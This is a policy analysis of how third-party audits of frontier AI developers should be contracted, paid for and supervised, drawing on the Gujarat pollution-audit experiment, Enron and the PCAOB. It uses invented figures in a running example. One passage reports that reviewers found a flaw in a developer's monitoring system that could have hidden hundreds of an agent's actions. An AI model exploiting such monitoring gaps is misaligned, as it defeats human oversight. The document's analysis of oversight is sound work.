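Under a pass-or-fail system, a company that narrowly misses the standard gets the same result as a reckless one, and a company that has passed gains nothing by improving. An auditor may also hesitate to fail a client over a moderate fault. Grades avoid these problems, and they work best when the auditor grades security, misuse and internal oversight separately, because a single average could hide a dangerous weakness in one area.

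Giving a company credit for the faults it reports encourages it to search for them before the auditor arrives. The auditor might list these faults separately and record how quickly the company repaired them. Credit should apply only to faults the company disclosed before the auditor found them. The auditor should also rate each fault's severity, because otherwise the company could earn credit by reporting dozens of trivial faults, much as companies often reported minor violations to the EPA.

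With all four terms, the thorough audit is worth slightly more to the company than complete secrecy. Together with the repair period, the terms also cut the advantage of a lenient auditor, who finds only one fault in ten, from 30.6 to about 1.4, assuming that a company with such an auditor would report none of its own faults.

### Standard terms and AEF-1

A developer that dislikes one auditor's terms can look for another with easier ones. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges that its member companies often have different goals for outside assessments and approach them differently. When four assessors negotiate separately with one developer, as at OpenAI, each also knows little about what the others have obtained.

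AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. If every capable auditor insisted on these conditions, a company could not get a weaker contract by switching auditors. That is not yet the case, since SecureBio tested OpenAI's Astra model in far less time than AEF-1 suggests. Transluce plans to use the standard to document its conditions at OpenAI, which will at least let readers compare them with those of other audits.

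Auditors who depend on developers for access can't easily enforce minimum terms. Buyers, insurers and legislators could do it for them by accepting only audits whose terms meet AEF-1 or a stricter standard. They would still have to specify an assurance level, because an auditor can work under good conditions yet examine very little.

### A checklist for signed agreements

The right to publish deserves the most weight because a company that can veto publication can cancel the benefit of every other term. If the parties refuse to disclose their terms, a cautious reader should assume the answer in the right-hand column.

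| Question about the agreement | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Can the auditor publish its conclusions without permission? | The company must approve the report, or can end the audit early to prevent one |
| Which models and claims does it cover? | It excludes internal models, or leaves the auditor no time for its own questions |
| Who decides on requests for more access? | The company decides, and the auditor can't report refusals |
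| Which employees can the auditor interview? | Only those the company selects, or only with a manager present |
| What can the company change in the draft? | Wording and conclusions as well as facts |
| When does the repair period end? | When the company says the repair is complete |
| Which faults must the auditor disclose sooner? | None |
| What can the company redact? | Anything "confidential" or "non-public" |
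| Can the auditor explain how redactions affect its conclusions? | The contract keeps its own terms secret |
| Who reads the full report? | Only the managers responsible for the work it criticizes |
| Who settles disputes, and how soon? | The company's executives, with no deadline |
| How do the terms compare with AEF-1? | The auditor has made no comparison |

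## Choosing, paying and supervising the auditor

Good contract terms are of little use if the auditor would rather not find faults. In most industries the audited company chooses and pays its own auditor, an arrangement called "auditee pays". An auditor that reports a serious fault may lose that client, and a reputation for strictness may drive away others.

### What a lenient auditor is worth

In the running example, whose figures are all invented, a thorough auditor has a 0.2 chance of reporting a serious fault in a given year. If the company instead chooses an auditor with a 0.05 chance, three-quarters of the serious faults go unreported, as they did under the vague safety framework, and the balance again rises from −$29 million to −$3.5 million.

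The table adds two of the rewards from earlier sections. If the company refuses an audit, it loses 15 in sales because of a public register, and if it accepts, it earns 40 from a group of contracts.

| Reward for being audited | Balance, thorough auditor | Balance, lenient auditor |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the usual extra sales | −29 | −3.5 |
| Register that marks refusals | −14 | +11.5 |
| Contracts for audited suppliers | +11 | +36.5 |

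The lenient auditor is worth 25.5 more to the company in every row because people who can't tell the two auditors apart reward them equally. The company accepts only the lenient audit under the register, and it still prefers that audit under the contracts, which make both worthwhile. It can encourage leniency without offering a bribe, by reappointing auditors whose reports it liked. Brundage and colleagues note that an auditor's bias toward a client can be unconscious.

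Supporters of independent verification organizations (IVOs) expect competition among them to produce better and more up-to-date standards, according to AI Frontiers. But under the main proposals, including the FRONTIER Act, developers would typically select and pay their IVOs, so the IVOs would compete to please the companies they examine.

### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest evidence on changing this arrangement comes from a two-year field experiment involving factories in Gujarat, India, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the state's pollution regulator (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

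Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired an auditor, who visited three times, measured pollutants in its air emissions and wastewater, and reported to the regulator. As safeguards, the state required audit teams to be recertified every two years, limited an audit firm to three years in a row at the same plant, and could revoke the certificate of an auditor who filed a false report. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper one cost around 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant, so auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

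The experiment covered all 473 plants subject to these audits in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
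3. Independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants under the old rules. The table, calculated from the paper's estimates, shows the share of readings within the legal limit.

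| | According to auditors | According to re-checks | Falsely reported as within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 84% | 56% | 29 percentage points |
| New rules | 67% | 62% | 5 percentage points |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the old rules, many auditors had apparently invented figures just below the limit. They reported 73% of readings for airborne particles as between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the re-checks found only 19% in that range.

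Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more pollution at plants under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

About six months after the last audits, an independent survey found that average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at the others. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues explain that accurate audits led only the plants that expected punishment to cut pollution, and the regulator rarely punished small violations. It disconnected plants or threatened to close them in over 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

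The researchers introduced the changes together, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, which is some evidence that the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers didn't randomize it separately. Plants were also no more likely to submit audits under the new rules, and about three in ten in each group failed to do so in the first year. The researchers tentatively put the benefits at $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300, and warn that re-checkers might start colluding with auditors over a longer period.

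### What carries over to AI

In the experiment, certifying auditors and limiting how long they could work for the same plant were not enough to make audits reliable while plants chose and paid their auditors. An accreditation scheme for AI auditors would probably have similar problems if AI companies still chose and paid them.

Other parts of the scheme are harder to copy. The researchers could assign auditors by lottery because 34 audit firms took part in the second year of the experiment. Perhaps three or four organizations can examine a frontier AI developer in depth, and one may already work for that developer or lack the right expertise. An AI auditor also needs months to understand a company. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where an auditor has to put a lot of work into learning about a client. An independent body could appoint an AI developer's auditor for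 three years, and the developer could object only by showing a specific conflict of interest or security risk.

Re-checks would work for some parts of an AI audit. A second team could rerun a sample of tests, confirm that the auditor examined the model customers use, and compare quotations with the original records. But two competent teams could honestly disagree about whether a model's safeguards are adequate, whereas two laboratories measuring the same wastewater should get similar results. A bonus should therefore reward accuracy on facts a second team can check. Paying auditors for each fault they found would encourage them to exaggerate.

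Gujarat's audits were also compulsory. If an independent body assigned the example company a thorough auditor, the balance would fall back from −3.5 to −29, and the company would refuse unless a buyer or a law gave it a reason to accept. A developer might also fix few of the problems in the audit report if nobody with power over it acted on them.

A small market may have one advantage. Duflo and colleagues expect reputation to work better where there are few auditors, but say recent American history shows that reputation isn't enough without oversight.

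### Arthur Andersen, the rating agencies and the accounting board

Their warning fits Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms in the world when its client Enron collapsed in 2001. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall that Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. Andersen had a valuable reputation to protect, but the prospect of losing business did not keep the firm honest. It lost most of its business within a year of Enron's collapse.

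Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, have a similar conflict of interest because the borrower usually pays for the rating. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave high ratings to many mortgage investments that later failed. Duflo and colleagues cite research comparing an agency paid by borrowers with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the agency paid by borrowers had more business at stake.

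After Enron, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The PCAOB is a private nonprofit that decides who may audit listed companies, inspects the auditors' work, investigates misconduct and sets fines. The law also restricted the other services an auditor can sell to a client. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission wanted to make companies change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't require it, and companies still choose and pay their auditors.

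Inspections seem to make audits more reliable without removing the conflict of interest that arises when companies pay their own auditors. In 2016 the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux studied foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, comparing those in countries that admitted the board's inspectors with those in countries that barred them. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. This evidence is weaker than a randomized experiment because countries that admit inspectors may differ in other ways. In 2024 the board's inspectors still found serious deficiencies in 39% of the audits they reviewed, although they deliberately select many risky ones.

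### Who else could pay

Changing who pays for an audit helps only if it also changes who selects the auditor. A developer that picks its own auditor can have a lot of influence over it even when a donor provides the funding, whereas a developer can pay for the audit without gaining much influence if someone else makes the appointment.

Koivula and Tlaie propose a shared fund that would select and pay assessors. Each leading developer would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million at 2025 spending levels. They compare this to the average audit fee of a large listed company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. This arrangement would also reduce the risk of breaking competition law when rivals pool their money. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body,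 to provide the initial funding. That would get the fund started quickly, but its rules would have to stop the founding companies from choosing its managers.

| Who pays | Independence | Scale | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The audited company | Weak if it also selects the auditor | Enough for any audit it accepts | Immediate |
| Industry levy | Strong if an independent fund selects the auditor | $10 million to $50 million per leading developer | Fairly quick by agreement, slower by law |
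| The state | Strong against developers, weaker against political pressure | Depends on budgets, and public salaries limit hiring | Quick through existing institutes, slow for a new agency |
| Insurers | Strong, but only for losses they would have to cover | Small at today's coverage limits | Depends on a larger insurance market |
| Customers | Fairly strong if they select the auditor jointly | Potentially large, but each can wait for others to pay | At the next round of contracts |
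| Philanthropy | Strong against fees, but the auditor still needs the company's permission | Tens of millions of dollars, at the donors' discretion | Immediate |

Brundage and colleagues think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention because both benefit from an accurate picture of the risk, but with so little evidence, they don't recommend any one model. An industry levy with independent selection of auditors looks like the best match for a law that requires audits. It resembles the Gujarat scheme most closely, its revenue grows as developers spend more, and it doesn't depend on the insurance market. Until such a law exists, philanthropy is the more realistic source of independent money, though Koivula and Tlaie consider it too unpredictable to support the whole field.

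### What auditors accept now

METR's standard policy is to take no payment from the companies it assesses, and it took none for its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. But Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt disclose in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that they accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.

Their report also shows that an auditor who refuses a fee can still depend on developers. The investigators say they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this influenced their judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but the admission suggests that an independent scheme has to guarantee auditors access as well as money.

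Accenture, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, has a more conventional conflict because it also works with Anthropic to sell AI tools to businesses. NPR found that neither company's press release about the evaluation addressed this. The relationship resembles Andersen's with Enron, though a conflict of interest is not evidence of a bad audit. A simple rule would bar an auditor from selling other services to a developer while auditing it.

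In the November pilots, OpenAI can in many cases approve the individual members of an assessor's team, according to Mother Jones. A company can legitimately reject someone who poses a security risk, but it could also reject the most skeptical researcher. Requiring the company to explain each rejection in writing would discourage this. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of the four organizations, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is a good sign of Goodfire's independence, but an auditor whose owners hope to sell the business to a client would have a strong reason to please that client.

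Apollo Research has changed from a nonprofit supported by philanthropic foundations to a public benefit corporation, a company that pursues a social purpose alongside profit. It said it had told its funders that this might happen. The new structure could help Apollo raise money and grow, but it may also make it more dependent on paying clients.

Press coverage of the pilots focuses on access and publication. A full disclosure would also state who pays, whether the assessor receives free computing power, what other business the parties do together, and when the assessor's staff may take jobs at OpenAI. The AEF-1 standard already includes questions about conflicts of interest.

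Auditors' staff may be tempted to go easy on a developer they hope to work for, especially since developers can offer far higher salaries. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for moves between developers and auditors in either direction. Developers have a reason to support limits on moves to their competitors, since they already worry about evaluators taking secrets to rivals. But the field is small, and a strict ban would exclude many of the people who know how developers work, because they have recently worked for one. Former employees may also still hold shares in the company. An auditor could hire them but keep them off any audit of their former employer until a year or two has passed and they have sold their shares. Making auditors' staff wait a year before joining a company they have audited would reduce the temptation to be lenient.

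### Accreditation and an auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose a program to accredit auditors of frontier AI, with several tiers and endorsements for specialties such as biology or security. A firm could then qualify to test a model for biological risks without being allowed to audit an entire company. Several firms could work together when none has all the necessary skills. The proposal leaves the program to organizations already active in AI evaluation, which know the work best. But those organizations include likely auditors, who could set standards that exclude new competitors or that they can easily meet. An independent board with a minority of auditors would reduce this risk.

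California's AB 1405 takes a lighter approach by creating a register of AI auditors. In its 2025 form, the bill would require auditors to enroll with a state agency before performing certain audits, and would let the public report misconduct by enrolled auditors. Collecting complaints in one place helps buyers check an unfamiliar firm. But enrollment doesn't show that an auditor is competent, and a weak auditor could advertise it as a state endorsement.

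Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors", modeled on the PCAOB, to supervise auditors after they are accredited. The nonprofit could revoke accreditation, and the government would have final approval of its standards. They argue that it would combine government authority with private-sector speed.

The threat of losing accreditation is more likely to keep an auditor honest if it has many clients. Suppose each client is worth $10 million in future profit to an auditor, and reporting a serious fault gives it an even chance of losing that client, an expected loss of $5 million. A supervisor re-checks one audit in five, always recognizes a concealed fault, and then revokes the auditor's accreditation. For an auditor with ten clients, concealing a fault carries an expected loss of 0.2 × $100 million = $20 million, so it reports the fault. For an auditor with one client, the expected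 loss is only 0.2 × $10 million = $2 million, so it conceals the fault. The supervisor would have to re-check more than half of that auditor's work to make it report. Because there are so few AI developers to audit, re-checks should therefore be much more frequent than in Gujarat.

The supervisor would also hesitate to disqualify one of only three or four capable auditors, because several developers might then have no auditor. Smaller penalties would be more credible, such as a fine, a temporary ban on new clients, or an order to repeat the audit at the auditor's expense.

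Re-checks can also cover a developer's fixes. METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's monitoring system and found a flaw that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI said it had since fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes. A supervisor could require someone to verify such fixes before the audit closes.

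### The auditor's own liability

An auditor who publishes an unwelcome finding may be sued for breaching confidentiality or damaging the company's reputation. Even a weak lawsuit could exhaust the resources of a nonprofit with a few dozen staff. Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbors for good-faith auditing that follows established best practices. A safe harbor law could let an auditor recover its legal costs when a developer sues over an honest, properly supported report.

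Auditors also need some liability for reports that are too favorable. Otherwise they would risk a lawsuit only for criticizing a client. But few competent firms would accept full responsibility for the losses an incident could cause. An AAL-2 audit might earn an auditor $1 million, while an incident in the running example costs outsiders $3 billion. New York's highest court faced a similar problem in *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931). It held that accountants who had been merely careless did not owe damages to a lender who relied on their work, though they could owe them for fraud. For AI audits, legislators could cap damages for honest mistakes at several times the fee and leave them unlimited for auditors who knowingly or recklessly mislead the public.

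A developer can also punish an auditor without suing, by not inviting it back. Koivula and Tlaie want a protected channel through which assessors can report interference, and penalties for companies that retaliate. In financial auditing, a listed American company that changes its auditor must promptly disclose the change and describe any recent disagreements, and the departing auditor states whether it accepts the company's account. The same rule would make it harder for AI developers to replace a strict auditor quietly.

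### When demand grows faster than auditors

Every measure that makes companies want audits also increases demand for the time of a few hundred specialists. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that requiring more audits can encourage auditors to produce low-quality ones quickly.

Suppose 60 people are qualified to audit developers and a proper audit takes six of them a full year, so they can complete ten audits a year. If a law requires ten developers to have two audits a year each, every audit gets half the work it needs. If half the work finds half the serious faults, the example company's balance rises from −29 to −12. The company has no reason to object to the rushed audit, and customers see the same certificate as before.

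Money can't quickly fix the shortage of qualified auditors. At the roughly $460,000 per person per year that AVERI budgeted, a single $50 million contribution to an industry fund would pay for more than 100 people for a year. But somebody has to find and train them, and developers are trying to hire the same people. A body that supervises auditors would also need experts, so creating one would at first leave fewer people available for audits.

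Legislators should base the audit schedule on how many audits the accredited firms can complete properly. They could start with the developers closest to the state of the art, require one AAL-2 audit of each instead of two hurried ones, and extend the duty to other companies as the supervisor accredits more auditors. In the meantime, part of an industry levy could pay for trainees to work alongside experienced auditors. If there are still too few auditors, the supervisor should publicly postpone some audits rather than let them be rushed, because a rushed audit would still give the developer a certificate to show its customers.
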